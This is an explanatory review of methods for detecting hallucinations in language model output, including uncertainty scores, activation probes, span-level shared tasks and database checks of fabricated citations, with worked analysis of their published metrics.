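The first factor is 1 if the token is in $\mathcal{K}$, the set of keywords picked out by a standard language-processing tool, and 0 otherwise. The term $h_i$ combines likelihood and entropy, after a correction that raises the probability of rare words relative to common ones. The term $p_i$ is an average of earlier tokens' scores, weighted by the model's attention to each, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. So if an early name in a sentence has a high score, later words that depend on it get higher scores too.

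All five methods average the token scores over a unit:

$$y(e) = \frac{1}{|e|} \sum_{i \in e} y_i$$

Averaging token scores across a name can hide an error. Suppose "Ramos Mejia" is a false birthplace, and a model gives "Ramos" a probability of 0.02 and "Mejia" a probability of 0.9, because little else follows "Ramos". With natural logarithms, the likelihood scores are 3.9 and 0.1, which average to 2.0. A correct one-token name with a probability of 0.1 scores 2.3, so it is ranked as more likely to be false than "Ramos Mejia".

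### Results with Llama3-8B

The main results use Llama3-8B, a model from 2024, as the proxy. The first five rows below come from the preprint, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), and the figures are the same in its May 2025 revision. SAR and Focus are also the best performers in the journal version, published in September 2025. Precision and recall are for the threshold that gives the highest F1. The false positive rates are calculated from precision, recall and the 15% base rate. The last row is for a detector that flags every unit.

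| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Best F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 60% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 25% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 19% |
| Flag everything | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 100% |

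On an average biography, Focus would flag about 31 units and catch 12 of the 18 hallucinated ones, with 19 false alarms. Likelihood would catch 13, but with about 61 false alarms.

The choice of score matters much more than the choice of proxy. Across the 17 models, AUROC ranges from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus and from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood. Bigger models are mostly no better. Llama3-70B gets 0.78 with Focus, the same as Llama3-8B, and phi-2, with only 2.7 billion parameters, has the highest likelihood and entropy results. The preprint mentions one exception, Focus run on Gemma2-27B instead of Gemma2-9B. According to its tables, this change raises AUPRC by 0.12 (0.28 to 0.40) and AUROC by only 0.04, but the text gives the 0.12 as the gain in AUROC.

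### Why a recall of 100% can be worthless

CCP has the highest recall in the table, and it gets there by flagging everything. A detector that does this has a precision equal to the base rate, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} = 0.26$$

The CCP row has exactly this precision, recall and F1. On the whole dataset, that means catching all of the roughly 2,800 hallucinated units and raising about 16,000 false alarms. The same happens with 16 of the 17 proxies.

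It may seem odd that flagging everything could be a detector's *best* threshold. The reason becomes clear if one rewrites F1 in terms of counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{units flagged} + \text{units hallucinated}}$$

Flagging another batch of units raises F1 whenever the hallucinated share of the batch is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.26, this cutoff is 13%. A random batch from the dataset is 15% hallucinated on average, so flagging every unit gives the highest F1 unless the scores can isolate a group that is clearly safer than average.

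Yeh and colleagues conclude that likelihood, entropy and CCP "over-predict" hallucinations. The scores do so at the threshold that maximises F1, but a higher threshold would produce fewer flags. The over-prediction arises because the scores barely separate hallucinated units from correct ones, and maximising F1 then favours a very low threshold.

The exception among the 17 proxies supports this reading. With phi-2, CCP's best threshold gives a precision of 26% and a recall of 27%, while with Llama3-8B its recall is 100%. Despite the gap in recall, CCP is an almost equally good detector with both models. The best F1 scores are 0.266 and 0.261, and the AUPRCs are 0.24 and 0.25. A tiny difference in F1 moved the best threshold from one end of the range to the other.

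CCP's AUPRC is also well above likelihood's 0.17, although their AUROCs are equal. The units CCP scores highest must therefore be hallucinated more often than those likelihood scores highest. Perhaps most units get nearly the same low CCP score, which would make the ranking informative at the top and close to random below, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

The researchers also chose each threshold using the test set's labels, so each F1 value is the highest that any single threshold could reach on these biographies. Someone running the detector on unlabelled text couldn't choose a threshold this way. A later section compares other rules for choosing one. Likelihood's lead of 0.03 over flagging everything is therefore a best case, since flagging everything needs no labels.

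In the 54 biographies where less than 10% of units were hallucinated, every method's best F1 was around 0.2. Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods struggle with sparse hallucinations, but some of the drop occurs because a lower base rate reduces F1. If Focus kept the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would be about 0.25 at a base rate of 5%.

### Correct names with high scores

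Counted by word, 36% of numbers, 34% of common nouns and 31% of proper nouns in the dataset are hallucinated, but only 12% of prepositions. Names of people have an unusually low rate for named entities, at 13%. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which named the person whose biography ChatGPT was to write.

This pattern helps Focus, because its keyword filter gives most function words a score of zero. Focus misses few hallucinated named entities but flags many correct ones, while on other words it misses more hallucinations and flags fewer correct words. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, for example, it skips "is" and "to" but highlights "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both of which are correct.

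Yeh and colleagues don't report a test of how much of Focus's lead comes from its filter alone, but their word counts allow a rough estimate. A rule that flagged every noun, proper noun and number, without using a language model's probabilities, would catch around 60% of the hallucinated words and flag around 35% of the correct ones. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, compared with 0.57 for likelihood. The comparison is loose because one figure counts words and the other counts units, but it suggests that a fair amount of Focus's 0.78 comes from picking out the kinds of words that are often wrong, rather than the particular names that are wrong. To judge how well Focus detects wrong birth dates, a reader would need an AUROC computed on dates only, and Focus's many false alarms on named entities suggest that it would be lower.

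Correct names get high uncertainty scores partly because several true continuations can share the probability. Yeh and colleagues explain this with the list of Hicks's films. The films could come in any order, so several titles are plausible after "films such as", and each gets a fairly low probability. If ten correct single-token titles each had a probability of 10%, whichever one appeared would have a likelihood score of 2.3. A false birthplace with a probability of 60% would score only 0.5.

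CCP should in principle handle this case, since naming one film doesn't contradict naming another. Its poor results suggest the idea doesn't work well in this implementation, which compares individual tokens that are often only the first fragment of a title.

A correct but obscure surname can also have a low probability merely because the model rarely saw it in training. Focus corrects for rare words, but evidently not enough to remove these false alarms. SAR makes the opposite mistake and misses many hallucinated names. In a biography that mentions the town of Santa Cruz, deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the sentence's embedding, so SAR gives both words little weight.

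Hallucinations are more common later in a sentence. They account for 9% of the first six words, 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. Uncertainty scores based on likelihood tend to be high at the start, when a sentence could continue in many ways, and to fall as the earlier words narrow the options. As a result, likelihood raises most of its false alarms at the start and misses more hallucinations towards the end. Focus carries earlier scores forward to later words, so it misses fewer hallucinations late in the sentence but also flags more correct words there.

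### Newer detectors on the same labels

Yeh and colleagues suggest looking beyond token probabilities to a model's internal states, as the trained probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) do. *Enoki* (2026) instead checks a text against outside evidence. It extracts factual statements, verifies them and maps the unsupported ones back onto the words of the text.

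*Enoki* reached an AUROC of 0.80 and an AUPRC of 0.55 on HalluEntity when it used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to extract statements. A version that extracts them with fixed rules reached 0.76 and 0.47. GPT-5.2, prompted to find hallucinations without task-specific training, reached 0.78 and 0.37, close to Focus's scores with Llama3-8B. These results come from two papers, so small differences between them mean little.

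The gain over Focus is 0.02 in AUROC but 0.15 in AUPRC, so the improvement must be mostly near the top of the ranking, where a reviewer would start. Some of the gain may also come from how the dataset was built. The claim labels record what Wikipedia supports, so a detector that consulted the same pages would be using the source of the labels it is tested against.

### Scoring overlap instead of units

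HalluEntity provides detectors with the start and end of each unit. In the 2025 Mu-SHROOM shared task, where teams competed on the same test data, detectors had to find these boundaries themselves. Expert annotators marked the hallucinated stretches in model answers in 14 languages. *COGUMELO at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) describes the two official measures and the team's own entry for English.

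The first measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either of them marked. In terms of the usual counts, with characters as the items:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

In one example from the task, an answer about the Spanish region of Galicia gives its population as around 1.5 million "as of 2021". The detector should mark "2021" and "1.5 million", 15 characters in total. Marking only "1.5 million" would give an IoU of 11/15, or 0.73. Marking "1.5 million people" would lower it to 0.50 because of one harmless extra word. Marking the entire 80-character sentence would score 0.19, which is the base rate, as it is for precision when everything is flagged.

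The second measure is the rank correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked that character. A detector scores higher if it gives intermediate probabilities where annotators disagreed. HalluEntity's yes-or-no labels don't show such disagreement.

Creo and colleagues trained three models on questions from an existing dataset, paired with correct answers and with false ones that a small language model wrote. Their best model, based on FLAN-T5-XL, had an IoU of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.03 and 0.12 for the baseline. Some other teams did better. These results aren't comparable with Focus's F1 of 0.48 on HalluEntity, which would correspond to an IoU of 0.32 by the formula above, because the texts differ, long names count for more when the items are characters, and Focus didn't have to find any boundaries.

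Like Focus, RoBERTa-Base, the smallest of the three models, wrongly flagged correct items. When the question was the year of the French Revolution, all three models flagged the false answer "1984", but RoBERTa-Base also flagged the "89" in the correct answer, "1789". Creo and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa-Base had learned which kinds of text are often hallucinated, while the two larger models also used knowledge of history. They caution against generalising from this observation.

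## Activation probes for fabricated entities in long answers

At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *hidden state* or *activations*, and the final layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether the current token belongs to an invented name. Unlike the uncertainty scores tested on HalluEntity, a probe must be trained on labelled examples.

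In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (September 2025), Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained probes for five open-weight models released in 2024 and early 2025. On one set of long answers, their best probe for Llama-3.3-70B flagged 72% of the hallucinated entities and 10% of the correct ones. Another language model labeled the entities as hallucinated or correct, so these percentages depend on the accuracy of its labels.

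### Long answers with labelled entities

The researchers built LongFact++ from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual questions, and made it about ten times as large. Most of its prompts are questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts behind landmark US court cases. Every prompt ends with a request for as many names, dates, numbers and other details as possible. The researchers removed refusals to the biography questions and avoided obscure court cases because models often refused to discuss them. These choices probably make hallucinations more common than in ordinary use.

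Claude 4 Sonnet then labelled each answer using web search. It was instructed to copy out the shortest span for each person, organisation, place, date, quantity and citation, search for evidence, and choose between "supported", "not supported" and "insufficient information". This took about 45 seconds and $0.70 per answer. The resulting entities fit the working label "structured-entity error" much more closely than HalluEntity's units, which include words like "is" and "and".

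Two instructions in Claude's prompt affect the labels a lot. First, an entity must be correct in its sentence as well as real, so "Sophia De Morgan" in the Lovelace biography would probably count as hallucinated, as under HalluEntity's rule. Second, Claude must be sceptical of obscure details and choose "insufficient information" if it can't confirm them. Obeso and colleagues count that answer as hallucinated. If a text correctly credits an engineer with 18 patents, but Claude finds no page that confirms the number, "18" counts as a hallucination. The final labels are therefore close to the faithfulness labels from the first section, with the searchable web as the source.

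### How the probe learns

The probe reads the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$ at a layer 95% of the way through the model, and turns it into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training a *linear probe* changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so the model stays the same. The *LoRA probe* adds small trainable adjustments, called low-rank adapters, to the layers below. These can change the hidden states to make hallucinations easier to detect, but they may also change what the model writes.

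A label covers a whole entity, although the error may sit in one token. If a person was born in 2003 and Claude marks the span "born in 2002", only the final "02" is wrong. The loss, which training minimises, combines two ways of handling this:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s \in S} \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ is the set of marked entities, and the label $y$ is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for everything else. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p$ if $y=1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ if $y=0$. The weight $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because most tokens are outside any entity and easy to classify.

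Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "02" and 0.1 to each of the three tokens before it. The first sum penalises those three low scores and comes to 7.0 before weighting. The second uses only the highest score in the span and comes to 0.1. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first. By the end, the loss is low as long as each hallucinated entity has at least one high score and each correct entity has none.

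The test also scores each entity by its highest-scoring token. Under HalluEntity's averaging, the false birthplace "Ramos Mejia" ranked below a correct name, but it would rank above that name if the maximum were used.

The drawback of the maximum rule is that longer entities have more chances to get a high score. If each token in a correct entity had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, the detector would wrongly flag 2% of one-token entities, 10% of five-token entities and 23% of thirteen-token ones. Training penalises the probe for such false alarms, which can reduce them. Obeso and colleagues apply the same rule to the token-level uncertainty scores they use for comparison, but these scores are not trained, which may put them at a disadvantage.

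### Probes against uncertainty scores

The probes for the two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 answers, some of them short, from all five models. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, with AUROC first and recall at a 10% false positive rate second. HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains mathematics problems, and neither was in the training data. *Perplexity* ranks tokens in the same order as the likelihood score from HalluEntity. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning varies when the model writes the passage again ten times.

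| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71, 30% | 0.64, 24% | 0.81, 50% | 0.78, 43% |
| Entropy | 0.71, 30% | 0.65, 24% | 0.84, 55% | 0.69, 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% | 0.81, 55% | 0.79, 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% | 0.95, 86% | 0.86, 69% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% | 0.98, 95% | 0.88, 65% |

If a long answer contained 60 entities, nine of them hallucinated, then at these LongFact rates the LoRA probe would catch six or seven of the nine and semantic entropy would catch three or four. Each method would also raise about five false alarms.

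The probes outperform uncertainty scores most clearly on long answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the LoRA probe reaches 0.89 and 68% on LongFact, while no uncertainty score exceeds 0.76 or 36%. On TriviaQA's short answers, however, plain entropy gets 0.94 with this model, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92. The TriviaQA figures are also inflated for every method, because the test set keeps only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

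Asking the model directly works less well than probing its activations. Obeso and colleagues had each Llama model say whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, and training the models to answer this question barely helped.

The transfer results make it less clear that a probe detects a model's internal signal that it is making something up. When a probe attached to one model was applied to answers written by another, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for the writing model's own probe. The reading model did not write the text, so the probe can't be relying mainly on a signal found only in the model that wrote it. It may be relying on what the reading model has learned about the subject, or on a style of text that tends to be false.

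Probes on larger models did better, but this finding is confounded because larger models also have larger adapters. Errors in larger models' answers were harder for all probes to detect, so the figures in the table may not apply to today's frontier models.

Perplexity does better here than likelihood did on HalluEntity, where likelihood had an AUROC of 0.57. The difference could come from restricting the test to real entities, taking the maximum, or using the probabilities of the model that wrote the answers. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of annotations but scored single tokens, and reported an AUROC of 0.46 for perplexity on LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Their results need caution, since the accuracy column in their main table repeats the AUROC column to four decimal places, but one would expect scoring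 single tokens to lower the AUROC. The second half of an invented surname counts as a hallucinated token even if the first half makes it easy to predict.

### Finding the entities as well

The tests on long answers count only the entities that Claude marked, so a high score on an ordinary word between two entities doesn't raise the probe's measured false positive rate. A user who highlights every high-scoring token would still see that false alarm.

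*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that has to find the entities itself, using LongFact++ prompts, answers from Gemma-3-12B and labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe located the entities and another classified them. The classifying probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. When it instead classified entities that the first probe had located, in answers from a further-trained version of the model, recall was 56% to 61% and precision 85% to 88%. The full system therefore missed about four in ten hallucinations, despite the classifying probe's high AUROC on marked entities. AUROC and recall measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much performance was lost by having to locate the entities.

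### Dates, people and organisations separately

The HalluEntity results left open how well a detector can tell false dates from true ones. In an appendix, Obeso and colleagues used a standard tool to sort the entities in Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact++ answers into types such as dates, people and organisations, and computed an AUROC for each type with at least 200 examples. Both probes performed about equally well on all of these types. A detector that relied only on entity type, such as by rating dates as riskier than people's names, would score 0.5 on each type, so the probes must be using more than entity type.

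Equal AUROCs don't guarantee equal detection rates. If the probe gave all dates higher scores than all names, whether true or false, a single threshold would catch more of the false dates and also flag more of the true ones. The types also don't separate invented facts from altered ones. The year in an invented reference and a wrong year for a real battle are both dates. Similar AUROCs for dates and people therefore don't rule out a gap between invented and altered facts within each type, like the one in the HAD results. The tool also has no type for citations, so it splits their parts among the other types.

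### What a perfect detector would score

In one of several checks on Claude's labels, Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator independently search for evidence on 50 random entities. The annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. Agreement is also easy to reach when one label dominates. If 75% of the entities were supported, a labeller who marked every entity as supported would be right on 75% of them.

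The researchers also built a test with known errors. They had a language model rephrase passages from Wikipedia and plant 904 subtle mistakes in 100 of them, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude found 729 of the mistakes, or 80.6%. It also wrongly marked 15.8% of the entities in unaltered parts as hallucinated.

Errors at these rates would put a low ceiling on measured recall. Let $\pi$ be the true base rate. A perfect detector flags exactly the entities that are really hallucinated, but the test compares its flags with Claude's labels. Its measured recall is the share of labelled hallucinations that are real:

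$$\text{measured recall} = \frac{0.806\,\pi}{0.806\,\pi + 0.158\,(1-\pi)}$$

When recall is measured against Claude's labels, a perfect detector's recall equals Claude's precision, calculated with the formula from the first section. Suppose 150 of 1,000 entities are hallucinated, and Claude labels 121 of them as hallucinated, along with 134 of the 850 correct ones. The perfect detector flags the 121 but none of the 134, so its measured recall is 121 out of 255, or about 47%. If 400 of the 1,000 entities were hallucinated and Claude's error rates stayed the same, it would be about 77%.

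These percentages are for a detector that flags nothing else. If it also flagged correct entities at random until its false positive rate reached 10%, it would flag a tenth of the mislabelled ones too, and measured recall would be 53% and 80%.

The LoRA probe's 72% lies between those two values, so on recall alone it could be anywhere from impossibly good to rather ordinary, depending on the base rate. AUROC gives a sharper comparison. Claude marked no entity where it missed the 175 planted mistakes, so such errors drop out of the test instead of counting as correct. A perfect detector would then rank every real hallucination above every correct entity, but would do no better than chance on correct entities mislabelled as hallucinations. Its AUROC would be 0.74 at a base rate of 15% and 0.89 at 40%. The probe's AUROC is 0.90 on LongFact and 0.93 on LongFact++.

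An actual probe can't beat a perfect detector, so some part of the calculation must be wrong for these answers. Far more of the entities may be hallucinated than the calculation assumes. Even a perfect detector would need a base rate of about 45% to reach 0.90 and 53% to reach 0.93. Alternatively, Claude may make fewer mistakes on natural answers than on the planted errors.

The third possibility is more worrying because the probe was trained on Claude's labels and may have learned to predict Claude's mistakes, which the calculation assumes are random. Suppose Claude tends to label true details "insufficient information" when few web pages mention them, and the probe learns to give obscure details a high score. The test then counts a success whenever the two agree on a true but obscure detail. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, where most labels are consistent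 "by construction" because the same prompts and tools produced the training and test labels.

Relabelling with another model gives only limited reassurance about the labels. Obeso and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4's labels on 224 answers with those of Claude Opus 4, and the probes' AUROCs rose by about 0.01. The probes are therefore not just reproducing quirks of Sonnet's labels. But both Claude models search the same web and would probably fail to confirm many of the same obscure facts. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reduces label noise by having one critic model review each answer several times. Repeated reviews reduce random errors, but a critic that can't find a page about a minor chemist will usually fail again on the next review.

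There are good reasons to doubt that the error rates from the planted mistakes apply to natural text. Text based on Wikipedia is easy to check online, so the 15.8% may be too low for obscure subjects. But the planted mistakes are slight changes to real facts, while natural answers also contain wholly invented people and papers. A search may expose these more easily, so Claude could catch more than 80.6% of natural hallucinations. The rephrasing may also have introduced new errors, although Obeso and colleagues saw no sign of this. If it did, some of Claude's apparent false alarms were correct.

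Having people carefully check a few hundred entities would help more than further calculation, because it would show how often the probe flags true details that Claude couldn't confirm, and that rate is needed to interpret the 0.90.

### False connections between real things

Obeso and colleagues describe relational errors as the core limitation of their approach, because there may be no single invented entity for the probe to flag.

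Their labels still include some relational errors. An entity must be correct in its sentence, so a real name used wrongly can be labelled as a hallucinated entity. Claude also sometimes marks a whole phrase despite the instruction to keep spans short. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the median span is five tokens long, but a tenth are about 13 tokens or longer. A random sample of 50 spans includes "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" and "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The academy and the senator are real, so any error in these phrases must be in the date, the election, the failed ratification or its cause. By a rough count, six of the 50 spans are phrases like these rather than plain names, numbers or references.

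The probes' recall on such phrases is unknown, because the published results don't separate them from ordinary entities. The long-answer results don't count relational errors for which Claude marked nothing. Suppose an answer claims that Lovelace stopped publishing because Babbage resented her success. If Claude marks only the two names and finds both supported, the false cause isn't counted as an error, and a probe that correctly gave "Babbage" a high score would be counted as raising a false alarm.

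*BALTO* (2026), a method for training models to hallucinate less, labels tokens in a different order. It checks whole claims first and then marks the words that make a claim false, which may express a relation or an attribute as well as a name or a number. Starting from claims should miss fewer relational errors, but someone still has to decide which words are wrong, and that may be impossible for a sentence like the one about Lise Meitner's prize.

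The MATH result is the best evidence that the probes detect more than invented entities. A wrong solution to an algebra problem usually contains no false names or dates, and the training data included no math problems of this kind. Yet the LoRA probes separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.88 for both Llama models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness.

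That is plausible, but the test is much easier than finding a relational error in a biography. Each solution gets one score, the highest of any token in it, and one label, based on the final answer. A probe could do well by recognising hard problems, without identifying which step went wrong. Length could also help, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and more tokens mean more chances of a high score. Perplexity under the same rule gets 0.78 with Llama-3.3-70B, and semantic entropy gets 0.85 with Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.03 behind the LoRA probe. The MATH result is therefore a reason to test probes on relational errors, but it gives little indication of what such a test would find.

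### Stopping before a wrong answer

A probe can score each token as the model writes it, and a system could use the score to stop an answer partway, provided the probe doesn't damage the model. With the default settings, the LoRA adapters made Llama-3.1-8B noticeably worse. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, preferred the altered model's responses to the original's only 34% of the time, and accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Obeso and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. With a suitable setting, the judge slightly preferred the altered model, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

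They tried this gentler version on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly get wrong. Whenever any token's score passed 0.5, the system stopped and declined to answer. They report the share of questions attempted and the accuracy on those, from which one can work out the number of right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
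|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rises from 28% to 50%. The system withholds 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the correct ones. Across the five models, it withholds between 46% and 71% of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this too many for real use, where people expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate.

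On Llama-3.3-70B's SimpleQA answers, the probe has a recall of 83% at a false positive rate of 55%. On TriviaQA, the LoRA probe for the same model had a recall of 95% at a false positive rate of 10%. The threshold explains part of the difference, since 0.5 was not chosen to keep the false positive rate at 10%. The questions probably explain more, because the TriviaQA test left out every question that the model answered correctly only some of the time. SimpleQA includes such questions, and a correct answer that the model could easily have got wrong is hard to tell from a lucky guess.

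## Fabricated citations: checking references against databases

Fabricated citations look like the easiest hallucinations to catch. A reference has separate fields for authors, title, venue and year, often with an identifier such as a DOI, and public databases like Crossref, PubMed and Semantic Scholar list most academic papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose citations for the large audit in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* because a cited work either exists or doesn't. A claim that Ada Lovelace tutored Sophia De Morgan takes longer to check because no catalogue lists such facts.

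The result of a database check is less clear when a reference is only partly real, such as a real paper's title listed with the wrong authors. The check then needs a rule for how much of the reference must match, and this rule has a large effect on which fabrications a detector catches.

### Matching a reference field by field

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a free online checker on the site AtomGPT.org. It works in five steps:

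1. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year.
2. The checker searches Semantic Scholar, which indexes over 200 million papers, for the closest matches.
3. Each candidate gets three scores from 0 to 100. The title score $s_t$ and the journal score $s_j$ measure how similar the wording is. The author score $s_a$ is the percentage of cited authors whose surnames appear in the candidate's author list.
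4. The checker combines the three scores into a total $S$ and keeps the highest total among the candidates.
5. A total of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 80 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated".

The total is a weighted sum:

$$S = 0.60\,s_t + 0.25\,s_a + 0.15\,s_j$$

The year doesn't count towards it. If the language model finds no authors or no journal in the reference, the checker uses the title score in place of the missing score.

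These weights favour the title heavily. A reference with a title score below 67 cannot be verified, because perfect scores on the other two fields add only 40 points. A reference with a perfect title and a perfect or missing journal already has 75 points, so it needs only five more from the authors. One correct surname out of five is enough, so a model could invent the other four authors and the reference would still be verified.

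### A hundred fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025

Neralla and colleagues took their test data from GPTZero's audit of NeurIPS 2025, mentioned earlier. GPTZero's software flagged references that it couldn't find online or in databases, and its staff checked the flags by hand, which left 100 fabricated citations. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the same 100 by their most obvious fault. Each class needs a different check:

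| Class | Citations | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | A search that finds no such work |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | The real authors of a 2020 paper with the wrong title, volume and pages | Checking that all fields belong to one work |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | An arXiv number that leads to an unrelated paper | Comparing the paper at that number with the citation |
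| Placeholder | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Reading it |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible but non-existent title credited to "Nanda, N." | A search for the exact title |

Ansari also gave each citation a second code for its next most obvious fault. Identifier hijacking was the second code for another 29 citations, so 33 of the 100 had an identifier that led to a real but unrelated paper. A reviewer who only clicked the link would have found nothing wrong with these citations.

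The percentages make the boundary between the two largest classes look firmer than it is. Ansari defines a total fabrication as a citation that has no overlap with any real work and whose identifiers are also invented. But he puts an invented paper called "Mineclip" in this class, and its arXiv number is real. He also did all the coding alone, so there is no figure for how often a second person would have agreed.

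The 66% also depends on how GPTZero found the citations. A search for false citations is more likely to miss a real paper with one wrong author than a paper that doesn't exist, so mixtures of real and false fields are probably more common in general than in this set. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder that also suggests this. In that study, GPT-4 invented 18% of its citations outright, and about another 20% (24% of the rest) had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number.

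### What the checker caught and missed

The AtomGPT checker labelled 66 of the 100 citations "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Neralla and colleagues count "partial" as a detection, which gives a detection rate of 94% (95% confidence interval about 88% to 97%). If only "likely hallucinated" counts, the rate is 66%.

Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that the test contained no real references, so the false positive rate is unknown. Technical failures could have raised the detection rate, because a reference gets a total of zero when Semantic Scholar is too busy to return any candidates. That zero counts as a success in this test but would be a false alarm on a real reference. GPTZero's own lookup had already caught all 100 citations, so the result provides little evidence about fabrications that escape a lookup.

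Neralla and colleagues attribute the detections overwhelmingly to mismatched authors. Their average scores support this only in part:

| Label | Citations | Mean title score | Mean author score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely hallucinated | 66 | 45.9 | 3.5 |
| Partial | 28 | 93.6 | 8.1 |
| Verified | 6 | 98.8 | 60.4 |

The author score separates "partial" from "verified". The 28 partial matches had nearly perfect titles, and a check of titles alone would have passed most of them. But the title score is the main difference between "likely hallucinated" and "partial". In 19 of the 66 "likely hallucinated" cases, the language model extracted no authors, so mismatched authors can't explain those detections.

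The six misses have these scores:

| Title | Authors | Journal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | missing | 83.3 |
| 100 | 33.3 | missing | 83.3 |
| 100 | 75 | 14 | 80.9 |
| 100 | 100 | missing | 100 |
| 100 | missing | missing | 100 |
| 92.9 | missing | 30 | 83.4 |

All six have near-perfect title scores, mostly because the weights prevent a fabrication with a poor title match from reaching 80. In the fifth row, the rule for missing fields also substitutes the title score for the author and journal scores, so the checker gives a fabricated citation a perfect total because of its title.

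Scoring missing fields as zero would have moved four of the six misses to "partial". It would also have flagged real references whenever the language model failed to extract the authors, since a perfect title and journal give only 75 points. A test containing only fakes would show the improvement but not these false flags. The citation in the fourth row would still pass, because its title and authors match a real paper and the checker ignores the year and any identifier.

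According to Rao and colleagues, the benchmark in *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, and Yuan and colleagues' system reached 97% accuracy on generated test cases but 90% on real-world cases. GPT-5.2's F1 score fell from 96% on the generated cases to 33% on the real-world ones. Detection rates on fakes made for a test may therefore poorly predict detection rates on fakes that authors have submitted.

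### Dead links and links that never existed

Models with web access often cite a web address instead of a full reference. An address that doesn't load might be invented, or it might belong to a real page that has since gone offline. To distinguish the two, Rao and colleagues requested each page and counted it as dead if the server didn't respond or returned an error other than 403, which usually means the site blocks automated visitors. They then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the address *stale* if the archive had a copy from any date, and *hallucinated* if it had none.

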